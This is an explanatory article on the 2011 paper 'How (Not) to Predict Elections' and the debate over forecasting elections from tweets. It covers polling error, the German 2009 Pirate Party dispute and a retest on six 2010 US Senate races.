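# "How (Not) to Predict Elections": the 2011 case against Twitter-based election forecasts and the debate that followed

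## What the 2011 paper asked, and how polls and forecasts are judged

*How (Not) To Predict Elections* is an October 2011 paper by three computer scientists: Panagiotis Metaxas and Eni Mustafaraj of Wellesley College in the United States, and Daniel Gayo-Avello of the University of Oviedo in Spain. It appeared in the proceedings of PASSAT/SocialCom, a joint conference on online security and social computing. The three examined whether messages posted on Twitter (renamed X in 2023) can be used to predict election results, as several researchers had reported. They tried two of the published methods on six US Senate races from 2010, and each method picked the winner in three, no better than chance. They argued that this was unsurprising because a good poll needs an unbiased sample of the people who will vote, and there is no way to draw one from Twitter.

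### Why researchers turned to tweets

Good polls are slow and expensive, whereas tweets around 2010 were free and mostly public, and arrived continuously. Researchers could also write programs to request them in bulk through Twitter's application programming interface (API). Gayo-Avello (2013) thought that open interfaces like this, along with earlier successes in mining search logs and blogs, were probably the main reasons for the interest in such data. Metaxas and colleagues also cite a figure showing that 22% of adult internet users engaged with the campaign on Twitter, Facebook or Myspace in the months before the US elections of November 2010.

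The encouraging results came mostly from outside politics. The official US flu figures come from a network of more than 3,000 health providers and arrive a week or two late. In *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, Culotta (2010) tried to get the same numbers faster from over 500 million tweets. He fitted a simple model to the first 20 weeks of the flu season, using the share of tweets that contained a few flu-related words, then used it to estimate the next 16 weeks. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the official series, where 1 would be a perfect match.

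Box-office revenue looked just as predictable. In *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, Asur and Huberman (2010) forecast it from the rate at which people tweeted about a film. According to the review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), tweet volume alone explained 93% of the variation in opening-weekend revenue, while blog posts explained only 29% in a different study. Asur and Huberman added that their method would extend to other subjects, including election outcomes. The technology blog Techdirt quoted that passage within days of the paper's appearance, in *Twitter Could Be A Good Predictor Of Box Office Sales* (2010).

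Even then, Culotta noticed that use of the phrase "flu shot" correlated with the official figures at above 0.9, although a burst of talk about vaccines doesn't show how many people are ill. The danger became clear in February 2013, when Google Flu Trends, a similar system built on web searches, was predicting more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, as *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts.

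Election forecasters also have much less data to learn from. The flu model had a new official figure every week, and a film model gets new releases all year. A country elects its parliament once every few years, often with new candidates and sometimes new parties, and each election yields one result.

### How a poll works

A traditional pollster starts with a list that covers nearly everyone in the population and picks people from it at random. What matters is that the pollster does the picking. Because chance alone decides who gets in, the pollster can calculate how far the sample is likely to stray from the population. The standard formula, which ABC News' *polling methodology and standards* gives for a 95% confidence level, is

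margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of people in the sample. For 1,000 people it comes to about 3.1 percentage points: in 95 samples out of 100, the share that a candidate gets in the sample should fall within 3.1 points of the true share. To halve the margin, a pollster needs four times as many people.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection. Metaxas and colleagues had 234,697 tweets about the Massachusetts Senate race. Using that number as n gives a margin of error of 0.2 points, far smaller than a typical poll's, but the result is meaningless because the tweets came from people who chose to post them.

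Even for a proper random sample, the margin-of-error formula covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for errors that arise when people are missing from the list, refuse to answer, misunderstand the question or misreport their views. Pew Research Center estimates in *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) that the real margin is about twice the one pollsters report.

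Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some people more and others less so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. Suppose that 60% of a sample went to university but only 40% of the electorate did, and that candidate A has the support of 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else. A has 52% support in the raw sample but only 48% after weighting, and so goes from winning to losing. The correction works only because the pollster asked each person about their education and knows the figure for the electorate.

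Pollsters also try to identify likely voters, because a poll that treats all adults alike gives too much weight to people who won't vote. Metaxas and colleagues say that pollsters typically select people who voted in the previous election. They note that in the 2000 US presidential election, 80% of registered voters cast a ballot but only 52% of eligible adults did, and turnout ranged from 36% among citizens aged 18 to 24 to 68% among those over 35.

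Pollsters still get this step wrong. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, the final polls understated the Democrats by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a usual error of about 2.8 points since 1998. Morris (2026) calculated both figures in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* and attributes most of the error to turnout models. In his own autumn polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected 14-point result. He thinks pollsters reached the right people but then excluded some they should have kept, and that the models relying most on past voting did worst.

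Not all polls use random samples any more. Cheap opt-in polls recruit volunteers through online advertisements and reward sites, and Pew has found that their errors may be twice as large on average as those of random-sample polls. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, adds that opt-in polls keep letting in fake respondents, some of them AI-enabled bots. Opt-in polls and tweets both suffer from self-selection, the bias that arises when people choose whether to appear in the data. This bias is harder to correct in tweets, because opt-in pollsters can at least ask everyone the same question and ask how old they are.

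### Measuring the error

Studies in this literature usually judge forecasts by their mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual vote shares, ignoring sign.

| Party | Predicted share | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 10, and dividing by three gives an MAE of 3.3 points. The signs have to be ignored because the signed errors, +5, −3 and −2, add up to zero, as they always do when both columns add up to 100.

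Including tiny parties can make a forecast's MAE misleadingly low. If the ballot also had three parties that won almost nothing, and the forecaster had predicted almost nothing for them, the total error would still be about 10, but it would be divided by six instead of three. The MAE would drop to about 1.7 with no improvement in the forecast for A, B or C.

American pollsters tend to measure the error on the margin between the two leading candidates rather than the error on each candidate's share. In an example from Stevenson (2026), *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, a poll shows the Democrat ahead by 2 points and she wins by 6, so the error is 4 points. In a two-candidate race, that means the poll predicted 51 to 49 and the result was 53 to 47, so each share is off by 2 points. Comparing polls with tweet studies therefore requires halving the pollsters' figures first.

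The errors of professional polls give a fair idea of what tweet-based forecasts have to match. Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, a four-page forerunner of the October paper, put the typical MAE of these polls at 2 to 3 points. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report* (2025), from the American pollsters' professional association, gives average errors of 3.0 to 5.7 points on the margin for state-level presidential polls from 2000 to 2024, or roughly 1.5 to 2.9 points of vote share. The 2011 estimate was about right and, if anything, slightly overstated the polls' error.

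### Naming the winner

Many claims about Twitter rest on a cruder test, whether the method picked the right winner. A forecast can do well on one test and badly on the other. If a method predicts 49 to 51 and the result is 51 to 49, it picked the wrong winner, but its MAE is only 2 points. If it predicts 90 to 10 and the result is 55 to 45, it picked the right winner, but its MAE is 35 points.

In Stevenson's comparison of final polls in close Senate races in the 2026 midterms, YouGov and InsiderAdvantage had average errors on the margin less than a point apart, at 3.98 and 4.88 points. But YouGov had the winner ahead in all five races it polled, while InsiderAdvantage did so in two of its four. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls across the country captured the direction of the election but understated its size.

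Luck plays a large part in calling close races. Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) points out that many contests end with a gap smaller than the typical margin of sampling error, so a sound poll may have the loser ahead. In a lopsided race, almost any method will pick the winner, so doing so proves very little. Vote shares give more information in both cases, so a study that reports only which winners it predicted deserves closer scrutiny.

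### Baselines, fits and forecasts

The percentage of winners a method predicts correctly is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, a trivial prediction that a serious method must beat. After the elections of November 2010, Facebook announced that its data had predicted the winners of 74% of House races and 81% of Senate races. Both figures are better than a coin toss, but Metaxas and colleagues point out that incumbents, the people already in office, won 84.5% of the races they ran in that year, and 91.6% in 2008. Picking the incumbent every time would probably have been more accurate than using Facebook's data. The comparison is rough because the percentages may not cover the same set of races, but Facebook needed to show that its method beat this obvious guess.

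This incumbency baseline suits US congressional elections. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, told his colleagues that a method no better than incumbency was just "a convoluted Rube Goldberg version of the baseline". Where several parties compete for shares of the vote, a more natural choice is the past-vote baseline, which predicts that each party will repeat its previous share. It can be hard to beat, because most people don't switch. AAPOR's task force concluded that a pollster who knew exactly who would turn out in 2024, and how each had voted before, could have predicted the results almost perfectly.

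When a forecast was made matters as much as how accurate it was. A retrospective fit is a "prediction" made after the election result was known. An advance forecast is published before the vote, using a method fixed beforehand. The problem with a retrospective fit is that the researcher has many choices: which names to search for, which days to include, which parties to leave out, and what to do with a tweet that mentions two candidates. Three search lists, four time windows and two rules for double mentions make 24 versions of one method. Suppose each version had a 10% chance of landing within two points of the result by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. Real versions overlap, which lowers the figure, but a researcher who knows the result can easily settle on a flattering version without meaning to cheat.

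Metaxas and colleagues therefore wanted four things settled before election day: how and when to collect the data, how to clean it (including the choice of keywords), which algorithm to run with which settings, and how to interpret the output. They knew of no method that had predicted elections correctly and consistently from social media before the vote. In May 2012 Gayo-Avello still hadn't found any paper that predicted a future result.

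"How (Not) to Predict Elections" also tested its methods retrospectively, but others had already published those methods for other data, which limited the researchers' freedom. The paper was not a pure replication because it changed the methods, for example by dropping tweets that named both candidates and devising a formula to turn positive and negative tweets into vote shares.

### The order of publication

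The dispute began in 2010, when Andranik Tumasjan and three colleagues reported that parties' shares of tweets before the 2009 German federal election came close to their shares of the vote. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) rebutted the study in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, which *Social Science Computer Review* published online in April 2011 and in print the next year. Tumasjan's group replied in the same journal in spring 2011. This formal exchange of comment and reply was over before the paper on the Senate races came out.

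Gayo-Avello and colleagues presented the short version of their paper in Barcelona in July 2011. In August, Chung and Mustafaraj's *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?* (2011) tested the published methods on a new data set and judged them inadequate. The full paper appeared in October, as did Gayo-Avello's companion article on the 2008 presidential race, *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll* (2011). His survey of the field came out in May 2012. The political scientist Henry Farrell soon responded in *It's tough to make predictions* (2012), remarking that despite computer scientists' claims, nobody seemed to have actually tried to predict an election.

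Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the 2011 paper. The responses came in later studies. Some covered many more races, and a few included forecasts issued before the vote.

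## Tweet counts that matched past elections, and the dispute over the German result

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) set off the dispute with *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, in which they simply counted how often people on Twitter named each of Germany's main parties before the federal election of 27 September 2009. The four researchers worked on business strategy at the Technical University of Munich. Most of their paper is about other questions, such as whether people use Twitter to discuss politics at all, and the comparison with the election result takes up little more than a page. But that comparison made the paper famous, and Gayo-Avello thought it had probably started the fuss about predicting elections from tweets.

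### Counting mentions

The group collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009 that named a party with seats in the German parliament or a leading politician from one of those parties. To compare with the election, they used the roughly 70,000 tweets that named a party. They counted the tweets naming each party, counting a tweet that named two parties once for each, and used each party's share of the six-party total as its predicted share of the vote. They also recalculated the official result as though only these six parties had stood, so that both sets of shares add up to 100%.

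Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues republished the figures in a longer journal article, *Election Forecasts with Twitter* (2011). The last column shows the gaps as they reported them, and some differ by 0.1 from the gaps between the rounded shares.

| Party | Tweets | Share of tweets (%) | Share of vote (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 30,886 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
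| SPD (Social Democrats) | 27,356 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 2.2 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 17,737 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| Die Linke (The Left) | 12,689 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| Greens | 8,250 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 3.3 |
| CSU (the CDU's sister party) | 5,748 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 |

The tweet count had an MAE of 1.65 points and put the parties in the right order. The last polls from six institutes had MAEs between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the tweet count did about as well as the worst of them. Giving each of the six parties an equal share of the vote would have produced an MAE of 6.7 points, so the counts were clearly related to the size of the parties. Tumasjan and colleagues went further, writing that the tweet count's "predictive power even comes close to traditional election polls".

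Tweets that mentioned a party counted equally, whether they praised or criticised it. One sample tweet in the paper, "Only a matter of time until the SPD dissolves", counted for the SPD just as an endorsement would have. The group did analyse the tweets' wording with LIWC, a program that counts words linked to particular emotions and topics, but they used it to compare the images of politicians and parties. They machine-translated the tweets into English and pooled them into long texts, so they couldn't separate positive comments from negative ones.

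The data also included the parties' own publicity. Tumasjan and colleagues found 82 accounts with "SPD" in their names and 57 with "CDU", and both sets named their own party in more than 80% of their tweets. About 4% of all users wrote more than 40% of the tweets. The researchers were surprised that the tweet totals still matched the election result so well.

They also tried to infer likely coalitions from the tweets. For each pair of parties, they compared how often the two appeared in the same tweet with how often they would have by chance. A value of 1 means no more often than chance. The CDU and CSU scored highest, at 1.25. The researchers concluded that joint mentions matched real political ties, citing the closeness of these two parties to the FDP, their partner in the next government. But the CDU scored 1.23 with the SPD, its partner in the outgoing government, and only 1.04 with the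 FDP. The FDP comes out ahead of the SPD only when the CSU's scores are averaged in, and then only slightly. Before the vote, these numbers could have supported a forecast of either coalition.

### Twitter as an information market

The researchers knew that Twitter users weren't typical voters. In the conference paper, they suggested that the large number of participants might make the tweets more representative. In the journal article, they went further and argued that a crowd can predict well without being representative, as long as it pools information efficiently.

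Tumasjan and colleagues took the prediction market as their model. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out according to the election result, and the price serves as the forecast. Traders in the best-known example, the Iowa Electronic Markets, tend to favour their own party, yet the market's prices were closer to the result than comparable polls 76% of the time. Twitter has no prices, but Tumasjan and colleagues argued that followers and retweets serve a similar purpose, because good information attracts more of both. As evidence, they cited a study of an account that made stock-market forecasts, which found that the account's follower numbers correlated with its accuracy.

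The analogy to a market is flawed because Twitter users can't bet against a party. A trader who thinks a party is overpriced can sell and lower the price, but a Twitter user who says a party is getting too much attention only adds another mention. The count excludes follower numbers and includes retweets, which made up 19.1% of the sample, only as extra mentions. Retweeting is also copying, whereas the theory of wise crowds requires people to judge independently. The researchers admitted that they didn't yet fully understand how information is weighted on Twitter, and they called this one of the most important subjects for further work.

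### Other early results

Tumasjan and colleagues cited two similar counts as support. A Japanese study had found that the most-mentioned candidate won in more than 80% of constituencies. Tweetminster, a website that collects political tweets, predicted the national vote in Britain's 2010 general election with an average error of 1.75 points. According to Research Live's *Tweetminster buzzing over election prediction*, this was on a par with the pollsters Ipsos Mori, Populus and Harris, and better than YouGov and several others. But Tweetminster correctly predicted the winner in only 69% of individual constituencies. National shares are easier to predict because local errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. Judging either constituency success rate also requires a baseline, such as the share of seats that didn't change hands.

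A paper from the same 2010 conference was less encouraging about elections. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor and colleagues (2010) compared the mood of tweets with opinion polls over time, using a method that Gayo-Avello describes in his survey. They labelled each tweet by the positive and negative words in it, using a word list from a program called OpinionFinder. A tweet with both kinds of words counted as both positive and negative. They then divided the number of positive tweets on a topic by the number of negative ones, so 3,000 positive and 2,000 negative tweets would give a score of 1.5. Repeating the calculation over time produces a curve to compare with the polls.

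O'Connor and colleagues found that tweet sentiment correlated with polls on consumer confidence and presidential approval, but not with polls for the 2008 US presidential election. They also read some of the tweets and found many that the word list had mislabelled.

Even the two successes are weaker evidence about elections than they seem. A ratio of positive to negative tweets isn't a vote share, because it has no upper limit and the ratios for rival candidates don't add up to 100. It can rise and fall with a president's approval without giving a figure for that approval. Gayo-Avello later made the same distinction between tracking one series of numbers with another, which can be more or less useful depending on its accuracy, and predicting an election, which is a single event.

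Livne and colleagues (2011), in *The Party Is Over Here*, predicted the winners of 2010 US midterm races by combining what the candidates themselves tweeted with other facts about each race, such as party and incumbency. By Gayo-Avello's account, their model was right 88% of the time with the Twitter data and 81% without it, an improvement he called noticeable but not substantial. Cutting wrong predictions from 19 in a hundred to 12 is useful if the gain holds up in other elections, but most of the accuracy came from facts available without Twitter. The model also didn't predict vote shares. Candidates' own tweets are evidence about their campaigns, so even if they help predict winners, they can't replace a poll of voters.

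### The Pirate Party

The main criticism of the German study came from Jungherr and colleagues. Their first publication on the subject, *Twitterprognosen, or why the Pirate Party almost won the 2009 election* (Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen, 2010), appeared in December 2010 on a politics blog at the newspaper site Zeit Online. Their later journal article dropped "almost" from the title.

The critics had their own collection of tweets from the campaign, covering everyone who had used a party's name or a politically charged keyword at least once. For the same six parties and dates, it contained 178,825 mentions, compared with 102,666 in the data Tumasjan's group used. The critics couldn't explain the difference because Tumasjan's group hadn't said how they collected their tweets. The larger collection fitted the election result slightly better, with a mean absolute error of 1.51 points.

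The best evidence for the original finding is that a second team, with different data and no wish to confirm it, got much the same fit. But the two collections differed from each other by an average of 2.18 points per party, more than either differed from the vote. The Greens account for much of this difference. They won 11.4% of the six-party vote, but had 8.0% of the mentions in the first collection and 14.2% in the second, even though both covered the same weeks on the same platform. The second collection also put them ahead of The Left, so its ranking of the parties did not match the election's. The two studies' similar MAEs make them look more alike than they were, because the MAE ignores the direction of errors.

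Jungherr and colleagues then added the Pirate Party, a young party that campaigned on internet freedom. It had strong support in online forums, blogs and Twitter, and the German press was speculating about what this might mean for politics. In a separate analysis of about four million tweets by more than 33,000 users, Jürgens and Jungherr identified the Pirate movement as the most influential group on Twitter during the campaign.

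| Party | Vote, six parties (%) | Mentions, six parties (%) | Vote, seven parties (%) | Mentions, seven parties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 29.0 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| SPD | 24.5 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP | 15.5 | 17.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| The Left | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Greens | 11.4 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| CSU | 6.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Pirates | – | – | 2.1 | 34.8 |

If votes had matched mentions, the Pirates' 34.8% would have made them the largest party in parliament and might have given them the chancellorship. They won about 2% of the vote and no seats. Including them raises the MAE from 1.51 to more than 9 points. Because the shares have to add up to 100, the error counts twice, with the Pirates almost 33 points too high and the other six parties together almost 33 too low, even though the tweets about those six are unchanged.

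Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the objection that it made sense to leave out the Pirates because everyone knew they had no chance of entering parliament. They replied that this knowledge probably came from opinion polls. A tweet-count method that relies on polls to choose which parties to count can't serve as an independent forecast. Without polls, the researcher has to count every party, and the Pirates then win the tweet count.

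The dilemma is slightly weaker than it looks. Jungherr and colleagues complained that the original study gave no reason for its choice of parties, but Tumasjan and colleagues did say that they had searched for the parties represented in parliament. A researcher can apply that rule before an election without looking at a single poll. But the method then forecasts zero for every new party, however popular it has become. A poll would show a new party's rise, which is one of the main things people want polls for.

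A method that used polls only to drop hopeless parties, and then estimated the size of the rest from tweets, might still add something. The Pirates' mentions are a harder problem. The party had roughly 95,000, nearly twice as many as the CDU, which won over thirteen times as many votes. Something other than the number of people who intended to vote for the Pirates drove those mentions. Leaving the party out removes the clearest case of this, but it doesn't show that mentions of the other six parties followed voting intentions. The estimate for a party with a smaller but still lively online following could have been a few points too high without anyone noticing before the election.

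### The choice of dates

The second criticism concerned the original collection period, which ran from a Thursday in mid-August to a Saturday eight days before the vote. Tumasjan's group gave no reason for either date, and Jungherr and colleagues could find no campaign event that explained them. They therefore recalculated the MAE for other periods, leaving out the Pirates to keep the comparison fair.

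| Period in 2009 | Length (days) | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 46 | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 38 | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 17 | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 10 | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3 | 3.34 |

The original dates give the lowest error of the seven. This doesn't prove that anyone searched for them, since a team may start and stop collecting for practical reasons. But the difference affects the comparison with polls. The tweet count's error of 1.65 points fell just inside the range of the six polling institutes, while an error of 2.13, the figure for the critics' data up to election day, would have been clearly worse than all of theirs.

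The extra eight days nearly doubled the error for the FDP, from 1.67 to 3.04 points. This is also odd, because one would expect a forecast to improve in the final week, as undecided people make up their minds. The error may have grown partly because the method uses a simple total, in which the busiest days count the most. Tumasjan and colleagues noted that tweet volume grew as the election approached, so a burst of talk about one party in the last week can outweigh a good deal of quieter talk in August.

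The evidence on the choice of dates is weaker than the evidence on the Pirates. The three-day period is a harsh test, because three days of tweets can easily reflect a single news story. The seven periods also overlap heavily, so they aren't separate trials. Without the three-day period, the MAE ranges only from 1.51 to 2.17, which would still be respectable for a free and instant measure.

### The reply

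In the abstract of *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) say that they address each of the critics' concerns and that their original conclusions are "well supported by both data and analyses".

Gayo-Avello, who was on the other side of the debate, reports two of their arguments, that Twitter data should complement polls rather than replace them and that the forecast hadn't been the main finding of their original paper. He found the reply unconvincing and saw these points as an attempt to tone down the earlier claims. He also noted that the paper's title included the phrase "predicting elections with Twitter".

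He was too hard on them on the first point. The 2010 paper already says that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting", so this was not a retreat. The second point also has some basis, because prediction was the last of the paper's three research questions. But they did call Twitter a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment, without limiting this to parties already in parliament. In the journal article they set out to investigate whether tweets could be "an acceptable alternative to traditional surveys", which goes further than complementing them.

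Tumasjan and colleagues stated their findings more carefully in the journal article. They wrote that their study covered one German election and that they couldn't assume the result would hold everywhere. But they strongly believed the fit wasn't due to chance, citing the information-market theory and similar results from Japan and Britain.

### What one fitted election can show

In the German election, the Pirate Party had a third of the mentions but a fiftieth of the votes. That one result is enough to show that the number of tweets about a party doesn't always reflect its share of the vote. The rule needs a restriction, which has to come from something other than the tweets.

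One good fit isn't enough to show that the method works. All six rows of the German table come from the same people talking about the same campaign over the same few weeks. The shares also have to add up to 100, so if five of them are about right, the sixth must be too. For judging how well the method would do next time, the table is therefore one observation rather than six. Nobody can tell from one observation whether an error of 1.65 points is typical or lucky.

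The critics tried only eight combinations of parties and dates, but the errors ranged from 1.51 points to more than 9, which suggests how much room there was for luck. They hadn't yet varied what they counted. Gayo-Avello found that some researchers used the total number of tweets, some the number of different users, and others various kinds of sentiment analysis, with no agreed way of deciding what counts as a vote. Jungherr (2013) later returned to the 2009 German election and compared four measures of attention on Twitter with the parties' and candidates' results.

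Selection also affects which studies get published. A team whose tweet counts miss the result by 10 points may decide it has nothing to publish, while a team with a close match can write a paper. Gayo-Avello calls this the file-drawer effect. Readers can therefore learn little from a handful of published successes unless they know how many attempts there were.

The critics' case also rests on one election. They showed that the German result was fragile, and that nobody could apply the method elsewhere without making up the missing rules. But they went beyond their data when they concluded that mentions on Twitter are not a valid indicator of future election outcomes, because some other rule for choosing parties and dates might have worked in other countries.

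A pollster with a random sample has reason to expect the next poll to come close, because the mathematics of sampling applies to any election. Jungherr and colleagues noted in passing that Tumasjan's group had given no causal link between tweets and votes. Without one, the only reason to trust a tweet count would be a record of repeated success under fixed rules. In a US Senate race, two candidates usually take nearly all the votes, so there is little choice about which parties to count, which was the main problem with the German result. If the method was sound except for its handling of the Pirate Party, it should have predicted Senate races well.

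## The 2011 test on six US Senate races

Metaxas and colleagues could check this because they had collected tweets about US Senate elections in 2010. They took the tweet-count method from Tumasjan's group and based a word-list sentiment method on the work of O'Connor's group. They left out the model by Livne's team, which used the candidates' own tweets, because they had no comparable data.

### The two sets of tweets

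The larger set covers the Massachusetts special election of 19 January 2010, between the Democrat Martha Coakley and the Republican Scott Brown. From 13 to 20 January, the researchers' program requested every new tweet containing either candidate's name. It gathered 234,697 tweets from 56,165 accounts, and the researchers considered the set almost complete.

The smaller set covers five races decided on 2 November 2010, in Colorado, Nevada, California, Kentucky and Delaware. It came from Twitter's "gardenhose", a feed that supplied a uniform random sample of all tweets. From 26 October to 1 November, the feed delivered between 5.6 and 7.7 million tweets a day. The researchers searched them for the candidates' names and found 13,019 tweets by 6,970 accounts, or roughly one in every 3,000 to 4,000 tweets in the feed.

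A random sample of tweets should show fairly well how much people on Twitter were talking about each candidate, even though it isn't a random sample of voters. The 13,019 tweets average about 2,600 per race, and a race with that many would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points on a candidate's share of tweets. With only 200 tweets, the margin would be about 7 points. The real margins are somewhat wider because several tweets often came from the same person. Sampling noise could therefore change the predicted winner in a close race, but it couldn't explain an error of 25 or 40 points.

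The researchers didn't limit either set of tweets to people living in the state, so a tweet about Brown from California counted as much as one from Boston.

### From tweets to vote shares

For the tweet-count method, Gayo-Avello and colleagues counted the tweets naming each candidate and divided each count by the total for both. They changed the German procedure in one way, dropping any tweet that named both candidates instead of counting it once for each. They explain that a tweet can't be a vote for both sides in a winner-takes-all race.

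In Massachusetts, this rule removed 47,368 tweets, a fifth of the total. This departure from the original method can't have changed any of the predicted winners, because counting those tweets once for each candidate would have raised both totals by the same number. Counting them would, however, have moved every forecast closer to 50–50, which would have reduced the error in the more extreme cases.

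The sentiment method needed more changes. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) had used a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words, and a tweet could count as both positive and negative. Metaxas and colleagues kept the list but gave each tweet a single label. They added 1 for each positive word and subtracted 1 for each negative word, then labeled the tweet positive if the total was above zero, negative if it was below zero, and neutral if it was zero. They ignored the neutral tweets.

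To get from these labels to a vote share, they devised a formula:

share(c1) = [pos(c1) + neg(c2)] / [pos(c1) + neg(c1) + pos(c2) + neg(c2)]

Here c1 is the candidate whose vote share the formula estimates, c2 is the opponent, and pos and neg are the numbers of positive and negative tweets about each. The formula counts praise for a candidate and criticism of the opponent equally as support. Suppose candidate A has 300 positive and 100 negative tweets, and candidate B has 200 of each. A's share is (300 + 200) / 800, or 62.5%, and B's is (200 + 100) / 800, or 37.5%. The ratios that O'Connor's group used would be 3 for A and 1 for B, which can't be read as vote shares.

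The formula also makes the forecast much less sensitive to the number of tweets about each candidate. If half of the labelled tweets about each candidate are positive, the forecast is exactly 50–50, even if one candidate has twenty times as many tweets as the other. When nearly all the tweets are about one candidate, that candidate's predicted share is roughly the percentage of those tweets that the word list labels positive.

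Metaxas and colleagues wrote that they had only tried to repeat methods that others had reported as successful. This is fair for the tweet count but less so for sentiment, because O'Connor and colleagues never turned their sentiment scores into a vote forecast. They had found practically no correlation (−0.08) between those scores and the 2008 election polls, and nobody had claimed that the method predicted elections. A poor result in the Senate races would therefore count against the new formula and the word list together, but it wouldn't overturn an earlier success.

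### Massachusetts

Brown won with 51.9% of the vote to Coakley's 47.1%. His share of the two-candidate vote was 52.4%. The tweets in the study came from before, during and after election day, so the researchers could calculate a forecast for each period.

| When people posted the tweets | Naming Coakley | Naming Brown | Brown's share by tweet count (%) | Brown's share by sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
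| Six days before the election | 52,116 | 44,654 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Election day (20 hours) | 21,076 | 21,123 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| After the election (10 hours) | 14,381 | 33,979 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Whole period | 87,573 | 99,756 | 53.3 | 59.0 |

In the six days before the election, Coakley led Brown with 53.86% of the mentions. Adding the tweets from election day would have left her ahead with 52.7%. Brown moved ahead only because of the last ten hours, when people were talking about his victory. Over the whole period he had 53.25% of the mentions, less than a point from his share of the vote. On that figure alone, the tweet count would have looked as impressive as it had in Germany.

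His win was big news because it left the Democrats without the 60 Senate seats they needed to overcome a filibuster, when health care reform depended on them. People posted about 670 tweets an hour naming only one candidate before the election, and more than 4,800 an hour in the ten hours afterwards. A third of all mentions of Brown came from those ten hours.

Even the close match depended on when the program stopped. Brown's running share crossed the actual result as it rose, and the collection happened to end near that point. Another ten hours like the last ten would have raised his share to almost 57%.

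Sentiment gave the opposite pattern. The tweets from before the election put Brown at 53.5%, only 1.1 points too high, while the whole set put him at 59.0%. A researcher who knew the result could therefore have reported a success with either method by using the whole period for the count and only the earlier tweets for sentiment, and both choices would have been easy to defend. Metaxas and colleagues wrote that they twice held back from "declaring victory", once for each method, and looked more closely at their data.

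### All six races

For the other five races, all the tweets came from before election day. For Massachusetts, the researchers used only the earlier tweets. They rescaled each result to make the two main candidates' shares add up to 100%. The table gives the Democrat's share in each race. With two candidates, a forecast that is 5 points too high for one is 5 points too low for the other, so the error in the Democrat's share is also the MAE for that race.

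| Race (Democrat v. Republican) | Actual share (%) | Tweet count (%) | Gap | Sentiment (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: Coakley v. Brown | 47.6 | 53.9, wrong winner | 6.3 | 46.5, right winner | 1.1 |
| Colorado: Bennet v. Buck | 50.9 | 26.3, wrong winner | 24.6 | 63.3, right winner | 12.4 |
| Nevada: Reid v. Angle | 53.1 | 51.2, right winner | 1.9 | 48.4, wrong winner | 4.7 |
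| California: Boxer v. Fiorina | 54.1 | 57.9, right winner | 3.8 | 47.8, wrong winner | 6.3 |
| Kentucky: Conway v. Paul | 44.3 | 4.7, right winner | 39.6 | 43.1, right winner | 1.2 |
| Delaware: Coons v. O'Donnell | 58.6 | 32.1, wrong winner | 26.5 | 38.8, wrong winner | 19.8 |

The gaps for the tweet count add up to 102.7 points. Dividing by six gives the paper's MAE of 17.1 points. The gaps for sentiment add up to 45.5 points, for an MAE of 7.6. Each method correctly predicted the winner in three of the six races.

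Metaxas and colleagues give Carly Fiorina 44.2% of the vote in California, which seems to be a typing error. The Green Papers' *California 2010 Midterm Election* gives her 42.17%, and Council for Livable World's *Senate election results* (2010) rounds her share to 42%. Using the lower figure changes the MAEs to about 16.9 points for counts and 7.8 for sentiment, but doesn't change the predicted winners.

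In Kentucky, the tweet count correctly picked Rand Paul as the winner but gave him 95.3% of the vote, when he got 55.7%. In California, sentiment analysis was off by only 6.3 points but had the wrong candidate ahead. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, used these two races to show how much the mean absolute error (MAE) depends on the race, and thought the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of measure.

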